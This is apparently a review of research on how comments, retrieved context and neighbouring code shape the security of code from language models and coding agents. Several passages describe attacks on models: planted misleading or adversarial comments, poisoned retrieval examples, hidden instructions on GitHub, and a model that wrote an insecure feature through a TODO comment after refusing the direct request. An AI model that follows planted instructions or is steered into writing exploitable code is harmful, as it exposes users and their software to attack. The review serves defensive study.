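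Tessa and colleagues suggest that any added clutter causes extra rounds of repair, which give the system more chances to remove whatever the scanner flags. They also doubt the scores, because 60% of PromSec's programs did not work when they ran it on another set of tasks that came with tests, and a broken program can easily pass a scanner. The comments exposing flaws should also have helped the repair system, since the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write them as a thorough security review with the type and impact of each vulnerability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models treat code as safe because a comment labels it safe. Tessa and colleagues also did not try these two kinds of comment on the methods in their study that write new code.

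Pearce and colleagues placed notes about a fixed vulnerability above an unfinished function, but their samples were too small to show an effect. It is still unclear whether a false assurance makes a current model leave out a safeguard in new code. There is better evidence that such assurances mislead models that look for flaws. In *ALIBI* (2026), misleading comments consistently led vulnerability detectors to withdraw correct reports. A study that uses a model as its judge should therefore strip the comments from the code first.

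### Orders

Programmers often use TODO comments both to point out a problem and to ask for a fix, as in "TODO: check divide by zero". In *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues collected 380 such comments from public Python projects and had Copilot write the functions again. Copilot sometimes fixed the problem described in the comment and sometimes reproduced it.

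In the division example, which comes from their paper, Copilot wrote no check when the comment began with "TODO", but wrote one when the researchers deleted that word. Copilot may have treated "TODO" as a sign that the code below still lacked the check, and the comment without it as a description of the finished function. One example can't establish this, but it illustrates how a comment that a person would read as an instruction could instead lead a model to write the kind of code that usually follows such a comment.

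Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, ran the largest test of instructions that ask for something insecure. They tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model completed 700 unfinished request handlers for small web applications, covering ten types of weakness, and each handler contained a comment stating an insecure objective. Each model also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. Five detectors, including static analysis tools and a language model, checked the results, and a completion counted as vulnerable if any of them found a weakness of at least medium severity.

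Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions were vulnerable with the insecure comments, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. One of the detectors used hand-written patterns that might have matched the requested weaknesses too closely. Without that detector, the rate under insecure comments dropped to about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two, still far above the rate on the ordinary tasks.

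The very large gap does not measure the effect of the comment, because the two conditions used different tasks, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. Every handler with an insecure comment passed untrusted input to a sensitive operation, whereas most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. A fair comparison would keep the same handler and change only the comment. The researchers had no such matched versions, and they point out that their detectors might flag both versions if the surrounding code already contained the dangerous pattern. The original rates may also be unreliable, because some of the weaknesses may have been in the code that the researchers supplied.

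Other studies give a rough idea of a fair baseline. On tasks that involved security risks but did not ask for insecure code, Copilot in Pearce's study and the models in Veracode's October 2026 test both wrote it about 40% of the time. If the models in Munir's study would have done about as badly on the web handlers without the insecure comments, the comments added roughly 40 to 50 percentage points instead of 75 to 90. That would still be a very large effect, but nobody has measured it.

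Munir and colleagues present the comments as text that a stranger might plant in a library or a code snippet. In the experiment, however, the prompt told the model to complete every part marked by such a comment, and the comment defined the task. Nothing in the prompt distinguished a stranger's comment from the programmer's own to-do list, so a model that carried out the comment was doing what the user had asked. The results are evidence that small models will write insecure code when told to, but they do not show that the models obey any instruction they come across in a file.

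The comparison between models is more informative about the mechanism. Four of the ten were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They produced vulnerable code in 86.5% of cases on average, against 84.5% for the six instruction-tuned models. In three cases the researchers had both versions of the same model:

| Model family | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
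|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% |

The instruction-tuned models were slightly less susceptible to comments than the base models. At least for small models, this weakens the explanation that models obey comments because developers trained them to follow instructions. Munir and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is not necessary for the behaviour, which is already present after the initial training. A likely reason is that in public code, the lines below a comment usually do what the comment asks for or describes, so a base model can carry out an order by predicting what comes next.

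The two groups may also have scored similarly because of the supplied code. If it often contained the weakness already, all ten models would score high whatever their training. Rates near 90% also leave little room for tuned models to do worse. The missing comparison on identical handlers would also help explain the similarity.

Tessa and colleagues varied the comments on a fixed set of tasks to test two older methods for making models write safer code. SVEN adds a learned signal to the start of a model's input, and SafeCoder trains the model on examples of secure code. The researchers had GPT-4o write comments that hinted at how to avoid a vulnerability, then negate them so that they recommended the unsafe option. The share of completions that passed CodeQL fell by 13 points from 93.7% for SVEN and from 89.0% to 80.6% for SafeCoder. Most completions still passed, which suggests that the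 models often didn't follow the unsafe comments.

SVEN also has a signal that steers the model towards vulnerable code. With that signal, the same kind of negated comment raised the share of secure completions from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the model had been following the comments, its code should have become less secure in both cases. The new comments seem to have interfered with whichever signal the model received, moving the results towards the middle. On the tasks with tests, the methods also produced very little code that was both working and secure. SVEN's share fell from 5.8% with the original comments to 1.3% with the negated ones, and SafeCoder's fell from 3.0% to 2.8%.

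A comment can affect security even if it makes no sense to a person. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) inserted short comments that they had selected for their effect on the model, and the share of vulnerable completions rose by around 50 percentage points. Most of these comments were hard for people to interpret. The tests covered 16 types of flaw in five programming languages, several open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and the June 2024 version of Copilot. For the two commercial systems, the comments had almost no effect on whether the code worked, though the researchers measured this on a separate set of problems.

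Researchers found these comments by deliberately searching for harmful ones, so they indicate how strongly a comment can influence a model, not what ordinary comments do. They are also evidence against the idea that comments matter only through their meaning. A comment that no reader could understand as a fact, a wish or an order can still make insecure code more likely, presumably through associations from training, and a team reviewing its files for bad advice would not recognise it.

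Munir and colleagues did not measure large closed models. They describe one exchange with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open model, which refused a direct request for an insecure feature but wrote it when the same objective appeared as a TODO comment. One exchange doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the form of a request may matter in larger models too.

The closest test of current closed models examined their actions instead of the code they wrote. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports on 43 attacks that hid instructions to AI systems in text on GitHub. Four of the five models never followed the instructions, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, followed them in eight cases. Some of the resistance consisted of giving no answer, which Claude Opus 5.5 did in 22 of the 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Such instructions are also easier to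 recognise as out of place than an insecure TODO in a half-finished function, where carrying out the comment looks like ordinary programming.

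## Benchmarks that control which repository code the model sees

The experiments described so far changed a few lines in or near one file. In a real project, whether a new function is secure often depends on code in other files, and the coding assistant selects which of those files the model sees. Yu and colleagues built the CASE-Bench benchmark to measure how much that selection affects security. They kept the task, request and tests the same and changed only the accompanying context in the prompt.

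### Earlier benchmarks built from real projects

Three earlier benchmarks also asked models to fill gaps in real projects, though mainly to compare the models. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models 120 web-programming tasks, along with the project's README and the files that a keyword search ranked highest. No model scored above 50 out of 100 for security. An answer counted as secure if a scanner with rules for that particular flaw raised fewer warnings than on the original code, and the benchmark did not test whether the code worked. The score also depended on whether a model could format its answer so that it merged with the repository. Only 0.36% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 merged and passed basic checks, so its security score, also 0.36, does not measure how securely it writes code.

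*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. It checks whether the code works by running the developers' own tests, and whether it is secure by running an input known to crash the program if the flaw is present. The top model, o3, wrote code that was both working and secure for 32.4% of the tasks when given five functions from a keyword search, and for 53.5% as an agent that could explore the whole repository.

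Across 15 pairings of agent and model, agents raised the share of working code by an average of 18.3 percentage points and the share that survived the crash input by 14.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents concentrate on making code work and do less about security. The two averages are too close to support this conclusion strongly, although some pairings fit it well. With one agent, GPT-5 gained 25.5 points in working code but only 4.7 in security. In a task from the spell checker Hunspell, the real fix checks that a position lies inside a word before reading the letter there. The o3 agent had access to the code that sets the position but left the check out.

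*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of retrieving context for 105 Java tasks, more than half of them about log injection. Retrieval helped models write more working code but hardly any more secure code. Even the best combinations of model and retrieval method wrote code that was both working and secure for only eight tasks (7.6%), so one or two lucky answers could change the ranking. General security guidelines in the prompt didn't reliably help either, and they cut the share of tasks for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code from 16.2% to 9.5%.

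None of the three benchmarks recorded which repository code would have made a secure solution possible, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because its context lacked a safeguard or because it didn't use one that was there.

### How a CASE-Bench task works

Each of the 145 tasks in CASE-Bench starts from a vulnerability that was fixed in one of 51 open-source projects. Yu and colleagues took the last version before the fix and removed the code that the fix changed, a median of 10 lines. They then described what the missing code should do, without naming the attack or the defence. The model gets this description, the rest of the file and any context the experiment supplies. It isn't told that the task is about security, and the researchers removed the commit history and other traces of the vulnerability from the repository.

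In one task, from the image library libjpeg-turbo, the model must write the missing code that reads the width and height of a GIF file. If the width is zero, the program later divides by zero. The task description does not mention this possibility, but the project's readers for other image formats all reject images with a zero dimension. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 four contexts that lacked such a check. In every run, its code passed all the tests but was vulnerable to a zero-width GIF. A fifth context, chosen by searching for similar code, happened to include the reader for Targa images. The model reproduced that reader's check, and its code was secure in every run. In another project, the same search could have returned a reader without the check.

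Yu and colleagues checked that their tests accepted secure solutions other than the historical fix. An independent reviewer wrote another secure solution for each task before seeing the historical fix, and 143 of these 145 solutions passed. The original vulnerable code passed all the functional tests, so those tests contained no hidden security requirement.

Two experts then marked the safeguards for each task and any exemplars open to the same kind of attack. The projects contained such exemplars in 74 tasks, all written by the projects' own programmers. The experts also classified how much of the repository a secure solution requires. General programming knowledge is enough for 41 tasks, as it is for the parameterized query in the running example. Another 67 need a function from the project, and 37 depend on a project-specific rule, such as who may edit a record.

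Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted every task three times under each condition. When the models saw only the open file, 12.6% of attempts worked and were secure, 44.3% worked but were exploitable, and 43.1% did not build or failed a functional test. The exploit therefore succeeded against nearly four in five of the working solutions.

### Context chosen for function and context chosen for security

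Yu and colleagues compared 13 ways of choosing context, most of them limited to 8,000 tokens beyond the open file. Researchers and companies had designed 11 of them to produce working code. The other two were CodeGuarder, which adds security advice from vulnerability databases, and source-sink slicing, which traces data from where untrusted input enters the repository to a sensitive operation such as a database call. Slicing retrieves the code along that path and any condition that can stop the data.

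One control condition gave the models a general security reminder, and another gave them security-themed code from an unrelated project. The most informative control gave them the annotated safeguards and the path from input to sensitive operation, which no real tool would have in advance.

| Added to the open file | Working code | Secure | Correct but exploitable | Secure share of working code |
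|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% | 22% |
| Security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% | 25% |
| Security code from another project | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% | 23% |
| As much of the repository as fits in 128,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% | 20% |
| Functional method with the most working code | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% | 23% |
| Functional method with the most secure code | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% | 26% |
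| CodeGuarder | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% | 29% |
| Source-sink slicing | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 30% |
| Annotated safeguards and path | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% | 40% |

The retrieval methods designed for function raised the share of working code by up to 8.2 percentage points and the share of secure code by at most 3.7. Yu and colleagues conclude that such context improves correctness more than security, which is true in percentage points, but the share of secure code was much lower to begin with. The method that added 8.2 points of working code also added 2.3 points of secure code. It would have added 1.8 if the extra working code had been secure as often as working code was with the file alone. Retrieval of this kind therefore seems to produce more working code of roughly the same security.

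The share of attempts that passed functional tests but were exploitable still rose from 44.3% to 50.2%, which is a problem for a team that relies on those tests. When the models saw 128,000 tokens of repository code, exploitable code rose by more than working code did, and the secure share fell slightly.

None of the 11 functional methods differed significantly from the open file alone. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of three or four points. The researchers tested their own versions of published techniques in a common system, and the methods may perform differently in the original tools.

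The security reminder raised the share of secure code by only 1.3 points. Exploitable code fell by 3.1 points, but working code also fell by 1.8 points because some solutions rejected harmless input. This is some evidence against the idea that the models can usually write secure code but don't because they misjudge what the user wants. If that were the main problem, asking for secure code should have helped more.

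Security-themed code from another project added only 0.3 points, which suggests that association is not the main explanation. The unrelated code may also have taught the models a few generic checks, so the small gain is even stronger evidence against association. The comments that Jenko and colleagues found by deliberate search had large effects, but ordinary security-themed text seems to have very little effect.

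Source-sink slicing increased secure code by 5.5 percentage points over the open file alone, and was the only one of the 13 methods with a significant gain. The 5.5 points are 45% of the 12.2-point gain from the annotated safeguards (the paper misprints 45% as 4%). Slicing's lead over the reminder and the unrelated security code was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the pattern across tasks makes the lead more credible. The table below gives the gain in secure code over the open file alone, in percentage points.

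| What a secure solution needs | Tasks | Best functional method | Source-sink slicing | Annotated safeguards and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 41 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| A function from the project | 67 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +14.8 |
| A rule specific to the project | 37 | +0.8 | +7.4 | +17.0 |

This pattern is expected if context helps by supplying facts. The best functional method found project functions fairly often, presumably because code that resembles the task tends to call them, but it almost never found project rules.

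Access control was by far the hardest category. With the open file alone, 2.0% of attempts at those tasks were secure. CodeGuarder's general advice raised this to 3.1%, and source-sink slicing raised it to 9.3%. Even with the annotated safeguards in the prompt, only 17.6% of attempts were secure.

The success of source-sink slicing seems to conflict with RealSec-bench, where Wang and colleagues also retrieved code along the path of the data but got inconsistent results. They suggest that their narrow selection left out utility functions and class definitions the model needed to write code that compiles. When Yu and colleagues removed the guards from their slices and kept the rest of the path, the gain in secure code shrank from 6.0 points to 1.2. This suggests another explanation, that showing the model where the data goes helps little without an example of the guards that should stop it.

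### Changing one element at a time

Whole methods differ in length, order and much else, so comparing them leaves some doubt about which difference caused a result. Yu and colleagues therefore started from fixed contexts and changed one thing at a time, using three of the six models.

Removing any one kind of safeguard from the annotated context reduced the secure pass rate. The loss was 8.1 points for a safe function that the new code could call, 6.7 for code that validates input, 5.2 for the rule stating what is allowed, and 3.9 for conditions that the calling code must meet. On access-control tasks, removing only the rule lowered the rate by 11.3 points. Replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length, in the same position, produced nearly the same losses, so the losses came from the missing content rather than the shorter prompt.

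Part of the effect is a loss of functionality more than of security, because a safe function also shows the model how to do the task. Of the secure solutions lost when safeguards were removed from the context, 56% to 62% still worked but became exploitable, and the rest stopped working. Conversely, adding the missing safeguards to the context from the method with the best functional results raised the secure pass rate by 5.9 points.

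Adding one insecure example to the annotated context raised the share of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, while adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6. The models seem to have copied the insecure example at least some of the time. The prompt still contained the safeguard and everything else they needed for a secure solution, so the example should have done little harm if they had used the context only as a source of facts.

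The exemplars came from the project itself and covered many types of flaw, so this is better evidence for copying than the 36 suggestions in Pearce's experiment. The effect is far smaller than the one Pearce found. Like Huang's study of commented-out code, this one did not compare the exemplars with repaired versions, so the exemplars may have served as templates that turned some failing attempts into working but exploitable code.

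The exploits also tested only for the weakness that the exemplar contained, so the experiment cannot show whether the model copied the exemplar or inferred the owner's standards from it. One way to test for inference would be to insert an exemplar with a different weakness and run the same exploit.

Models are also vulnerable to bad examples that someone plants on purpose. Some assistants retrieve examples from large collections of public code, and attackers can add code to these collections. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that one vulnerable example could leave up to 48% of the generated code vulnerable if the attacker knew what programmers would ask for. That figure comes from CodeLlama, an older model, and is the total share of vulnerable code, not the increase caused by the poisoning.

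Insecure exemplars may also explain why more context is not always better. The search for similar code raised the secure pass rate from 13.5% with the open file alone to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of context, but the rate fell to 14.6% with 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of contexts with an insecure exemplar grew from 41% to 90%, apparently counting only tasks whose projects contain one. Length alone did little harm, since appending up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the share of exploitable solutions by at most 0.9 points. The 2-point fall in the secure pass rate could be due to chance, but two other methods peaked even earlier, at 4,000 tokens.

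Studies that don't measure security have also found mixed effects from longer contexts. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models predicted the output of code in a repository. Increasing the context from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens raised one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 36.0% to 40.3% but lowered its code-specialised counterpart's score from 40.4% to 37.8%. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of context depends on its relevance and on whether the model can follow the constraints in it.

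### Safeguards that are hard to find or recognise

A safeguard in the prompt can still have little effect. Yu and colleagues moved the same safeguard to different places in contexts of different lengths. Putting it in the middle reduced secure code by 0.6 points when the context had 4,000 tokens, but by 5.9 points when it had 64,000. Irrelevant code can therefore weaken a safeguard that it surrounds, even though adding such code at the end of the prompt has almost no effect.

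The secure pass rate also fell by 3.1 points when the researchers gave a safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository. The drop was 4.6 points on web tasks and 1.2 on memory-safety tasks, perhaps because a bounds check is recognisable from its code, while a permission check may be hard to recognise without a name like `check_permission`.

The hardest safeguards to find are those in files that have little in common with the new code. OpenEMR, an open-source system for medical records, had a flaw of this kind that let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The missing code belonged in the page that saves amendments. The project had a specific permission for this, but the only place that revealed it was a page showing the patient's general details, which used the permission to decide whether to display a panel. In simplified form, the relevant code looked like this:

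```php
// demographics.php: decides whether to show the amendments panel
aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment', '', 'write')

// add_edit_amendments.php: below the gap, used only to draw the form
aclCheckCore('patients', 'trans')
```

The second line, which was the easiest to find because it was in the open file, checks the wrong permission. Two neighbouring pages that list and print amendments had no check.

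Each of the six models ran three times under each condition, giving 18 attempts per condition. With the open file alone, no attempt was secure. The functional methods produced at most three secure solutions, because they favoured the neighbouring pages, which resemble the missing code but lack the check. One of these methods retrieved the right file but placed it after the neighbouring pages. CodeGuarder's general advice led to one secure solution. Other attempts with that advice checked only that the user was logged in, which the attacker was, or required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician in the functional tests.

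Source-sink slicing, which followed the request from the form where it started, led to six secure solutions, while the annotated context led to 12 in 18 attempts. In four of the six failed attempts with the annotated context, the model checked the right permission, but only after the program had processed the request. Yu and colleagues picked this task because the conditions differed more on it than on any other access-control task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

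The case also shows a drawback of keeping security rules in one central place, which is otherwise sensible engineering. A central permission rule rarely looks like the code it applies to, so a search for similar code tends to miss the rule and return neighbouring pages with the same flaw. Yu and colleagues recommend that tools search explicitly for safeguards and check retrieved examples before using them as templates.

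The results suggest that a project's owners could make AI-written code more secure by fixing a flaw in all similar files at once, giving security functions descriptive names, and making distant rules easy to find from the code they govern. The renaming experiment supports the advice about names fairly directly. The other two suggestions are inferences, since nobody reorganised a project and measured the effect.

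Better retrieval would still leave many failures. Yu and colleagues labelled each exploitable solution with one or more probable causes. Exploitable attempts with no adequate safeguard in the context fell from 20.6 per 100 with the functional methods to 12.3 with the two security methods, but attempts that ignored a safeguard or used it wrongly rose from 10.7 to 21.3. Automatic rules assigned the labels and were right for 72% to 94% of a manually checked sample, depending on the label. The label for copying an exemplar was the least reliable, so the study's estimate that 19% of exploitable solutions involved copying one is rough.

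### What agents searched for

An agent could solve the retrieval problem by looking for safeguards itself. Yu and colleagues ran two agents on the same tasks: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the research agent SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, separately, GPT-5.4. Newer models now outperform these two models. The agents could read and run the whole repository but edit only the missing section.

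The agents wrote more working code than the best functional retrieval method with the same model, by 2.7 to 7.1 points, but the share of secure code differed by only -1.3 to +0.5 points. The agents' secure pass rates were between 16.1% and 18.4%, and more than half of their attempts were correct but exploitable. They read 127,000 to 204,000 tokens of repository code and cost 12 to 18 times as much as simple retrieval.

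Despite all this reading, the agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. They saw an insecure exemplar in 43% to 51% of the runs on tasks whose projects contained one. Of their search queries, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. Counting every query with a security purpose, including searches for safeguards whose names don't suggest security, raised the security share only to 13%.

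When agents found and used the safeguard, 34.5% of runs were secure, compared with 12.7% when they never saw it. These figures may exaggerate the benefit of finding a safeguard, because the tasks where it is easy to find may also be easier in other ways. The removal experiments still make a causal effect likely. When agents saw the safeguard, they did not use it 41% of the time, and only 15.8% of those runs were secure.

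Agents that saw an insecure example also wrote exploitable code more often, in 61.6% of runs compared with 48.4%, but here too the tasks may have differed between the groups. A stronger test would let the agent search freely through versions of a repository that differ only in the security of related code, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* does.

Six of the 51 projects supplied 67 of the 145 tasks, so the habits of a few development teams could have shaped the results. When Yu and colleagues gave every project equal weight, source-sink slicing still gained 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 in the main comparison of retrieval methods. They describe the agent runs as exploratory and did not design them to test specific predictions made in advance.

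### When scanners and exploits disagree

Most studies of context have used static analysis, so it matters whether a scanner would have led to the same conclusions. Yu and colleagues used searches written for each type of flaw to scan all 28,984 working solutions from their comparison of context conditions.

| | Resisted the exploit | Fell to the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from the scanner | 5,138 | 8,778 |
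| Warning from the scanner | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The scan and the exploit disagreed on 36.8% of the solutions. The exploit succeeded against 63% of the code that passed the scan. For example, a solution might contain an off-by-one bounds check, which looks like a defence but does not work. Some of the scan's 1,901 warnings on code that resisted the exploit may be correct, because the exploit tries only one attack.

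The 63% rate applies to tasks built around known flaws and would be much lower for everyday code. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested 654 Python samples that two other scanners had passed and found evidence of a working exploit for 95 of them, or 14.5%. A small language model chose which samples to attack and wrote the exploits, so it may have missed other exploitable samples. The samples came from security test collections, and the rate might differ for a coding assistant working in a real project.

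Scanners can also get the overall share of secure samples roughly right while misclassifying individual ones. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check each of 1,080 samples written by GPT-4o for one specified flaw. The reviewers judged 61% secure and the scanner Semgrep passed 60%, but its results matched theirs on only 65% of the samples. Another scanner, CodeQL, passed 80% of the samples and found only about a third of the flaws.

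In CASE-Bench, such errors affected some conditions more than others, which matters for research on context because it distorts comparisons between conditions. The scanner and the exploits ranked the 13 methods differently, with the scanner favouring CodeGuarder and the functional method that produced the most working code. Yu and colleagues suspect that some methods lead to code that merely contains defensive patterns.

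Their checks also point to a possible bias in studies of copying. The scanner missed 17% of the original vulnerable code but 40% of the exploitable code that the models wrote, so it seems to detect the historical form of a flaw better than a new version of it. If so, a study that inserts a known flaw and then scans for it, as Huang and colleagues did with commented-out code, may overstate the harm from inserting it, because the scanner would miss fewer copied flaws than new versions of the same mistake.

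## Experiments with agents that read the repository themselves

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Chenhao Sun and three colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents the same task in repositories that differed only in whether related code was secure, a comparison missing from the CASE-Bench agent runs. The researchers tested five models released between July and September 2026: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

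### The same task in two repositories

Sun's group writes R⁺ for a repository whose related code is secure and R⁻ for one whose related code has flaws. Related code is existing code that does a similar job, such as reading the same kind of input. If the task can stand alone, there is also a version without related code, R⁰. The request is the same in every version, and by default it doesn't mention the related code.

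The score is the secure pass rate. Each attempt gets a 1 or a 0:

score = pass × sec₁ × sec₂ × …

Here "pass" is 1 if the code works, and each "sec" is 1 if the code resists the exploits for one type of flaw. A single failure makes the product zero. The score for a version of the repository is the average of this product over all attempts and tasks, and the gap is the score in R⁺ minus the score in R⁻.

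Suppose an agent writes the customer search four times in R⁻, and the tests cover SQL injection and a missing permission check:

| Attempt | Works | Resists injection | Checks permission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score is 25%. The fourth attempt counts as a failure even though no exploit succeeded, because the code does not work. If three of four attempts succeed in R⁺, the score there is 75% and the gap is 50 percentage points. The study writes these differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points.

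### Web applications beside independent neighbours

In the first setting, an agent writes a small web application, such as a quiz builder or an auction site, in a folder next to other finished applications. The new application doesn't use the finished ones, so the agent could ignore them. The 96 tasks consist of 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The exploits cover seven types of flaw, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak password storage and missing permission checks.

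The researchers needed neighbours that differed only in security, so they had two smaller models write working applications, then prepared patches that add or remove the protection against each type of flaw. They inspected every patch to make sure it fixed the underlying pattern and did not just block the test attacks. Each task had up to five neighbours that shared at least one possible type of flaw with the new application.

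| Change from having no neighbours, in percentage points | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure neighbours | -4.5 | -2.1 | about -3.5 | -3.4 |
| Secure neighbours | +1.4 | about +2.8 | +9.0 | +4.4 |
| Gap between secure and insecure | 5.9 | about 4.9 | 12.5 | 7.8 |

(The approximate figures follow from the published averages and gaps.)

These effects are small, and some could be noise. Each agent made three attempts per task, or 288 per condition. If the attempts were independent, chance could produce a difference of four or five points between two conditions even with all three agents pooled. The average gap of 7.8 points is larger than that, but the 3.4-point loss from insecure neighbours is not. That loss is more believable because the effect had the same direction for all three agents, and because the effects grew with the amount of related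 code. In a further test, where the request told agents to follow the existing style, going from one neighbour to five increased both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones for all three agents.

### Missing code in real C and C++ projects

The second setting uses real projects and produces much larger effects. Sun and colleagues began with CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 memory-safety flaws from open-source software, each with a fix and an input that triggers the flaw. In 804 cases the fix changed a single function, and in 253 of those a search found similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20, from five projects including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. They removed the code around each flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a short description that did not mention security.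 They did this with two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure.

One task comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The missing code builds a file path for one brand of card, and the driver for another brand, MyEID, contains almost the same function. In simplified form, with plainer names, the MyEID code looks like this:

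```c
path = parent_directory_path;

/* only in the secure version of the repository */
if (path.length >= MAX_PATH_LENGTH - 2)
    return ERROR;

append_byte(path, file_number / 256);
append_byte(path, file_number % 256);
```

The last two lines add two bytes to the path. If the path is already full, the check stops them from writing past the end of the memory reserved for it. The study includes two of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, one from each version of the repository. In both, the agent found the MyEID function, said it would apply the same logic, and reproduced it. When the neighbouring driver had the check, the agent copied that too and the exploit failed, but the program crashed in the run where the driver lacked it.

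Across all 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% with secure related code and 42% with insecure related code. This 49-point gap was the largest among the five agents, whose gaps averaged 35.4 points and were all at least 25. Each agent made 100 attempts in each version, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but 20 tasks from five projects are a narrow sample of software.

The scores are probably too high. Code counts as working if the project builds, because the task descriptions don't specify the missing code closely enough for functional tests. An attempt that builds but does the wrong thing therefore counts as a success if the exploit fails, so the 91% can't be compared with the secure pass rates in CASE-Bench. The gap between the two versions is safer to use, since both have the same weakness.

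Agents may also have remembered the real code from training. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling it in 64% of its reasoning traces, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs, though every attempt failed. Agents would have had the same memory in both versions, so it is very unlikely to have caused the gap.

The 35.4 points in one setting should be compared with the 7.8 in the other. The C and C++ tasks have no version without related code, because the projects would not make sense without it, so they have no counterpart to the 3.4-point drop in security from insecure neighbouring code. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between the settings to whether the agent needs to read existing code. It has to read the surrounding project to fill in missing code, but it can write a separate web application without reading the code around it.

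The researchers' choice of tasks probably contributed as well. They kept a C or C++ task only if the project had code that closely resembled the missing part, which is where copying should be strongest, whereas the web neighbours only had to share a type of flaw with the new application. The scoring also matters, because a web attempt had to pass every functional test and resist every exploit, often for four or five types of flaw. Many attempts presumably failed for reasons unrelated to the neighbours, so different neighbours would not have changed their scores.

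The C and C++ gap may also come partly from copying and partly from missing facts. The agent can learn from the secure MyEID function that paths have a maximum length, what the limit is called and which error to return. Removing the check removes that information and leaves the agent an insecure example to copy. The study had no neutral version, so it can't separate the two effects. The researchers did confirm that each project contained enough information elsewhere for an agent to find and avoid the flaw, so the facts were still available but harder to find.

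### Instructions about existing code

Sun and colleagues also added a sentence or two to the request. In one version, they told the agent to look at how the existing code was organized and "follow the same structure and code style". In another, they told it to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In a third, they reminded it to follow good security practice, without mentioning the existing code.

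| Added to the request | Gap between secure and insecure repositories, C and C++ tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or a security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

The instruction to follow the existing style widened the gap for all five agents. Many programmers would make this ordinary request, and a careful human colleague would not take it as permission to omit a bounds check. In the web setting, the instruction doubled the harm that insecure neighbours did to GLM 5.3's code, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbours, so it would improve security in a project with secure code.

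The warning about existing bugs narrowed the gap for every agent on the C and C++ tasks. Its effect on the web tasks was less consistent. Compared with no instruction, it removed the harm from insecure neighbours for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3, and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours for all three agents. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure, whereas a programmer who heeded the warning would reject only the bad examples.

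The security reminder improved the code in both versions of the C and C++ projects. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 91% to 100% with secure related code and from 42% to 68% with insecure related code. The gap between the two narrowed from 49 points to 32, partly because the higher score could rise by only nine points. In the web setting, the reminder greatly improved applications that had no neighbours, and secure neighbours then added little or nothing. This suggests that secure neighbours had helped in much the same way as the reminder, by prompting the agents to use defences they already knew.

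The reminder worked far better here than in CASE-Bench, where it added 1.3 points. Many CASE-Bench tasks depend on project-specific rules that a general reminder can't supply, while most of the web flaws have standard defences.

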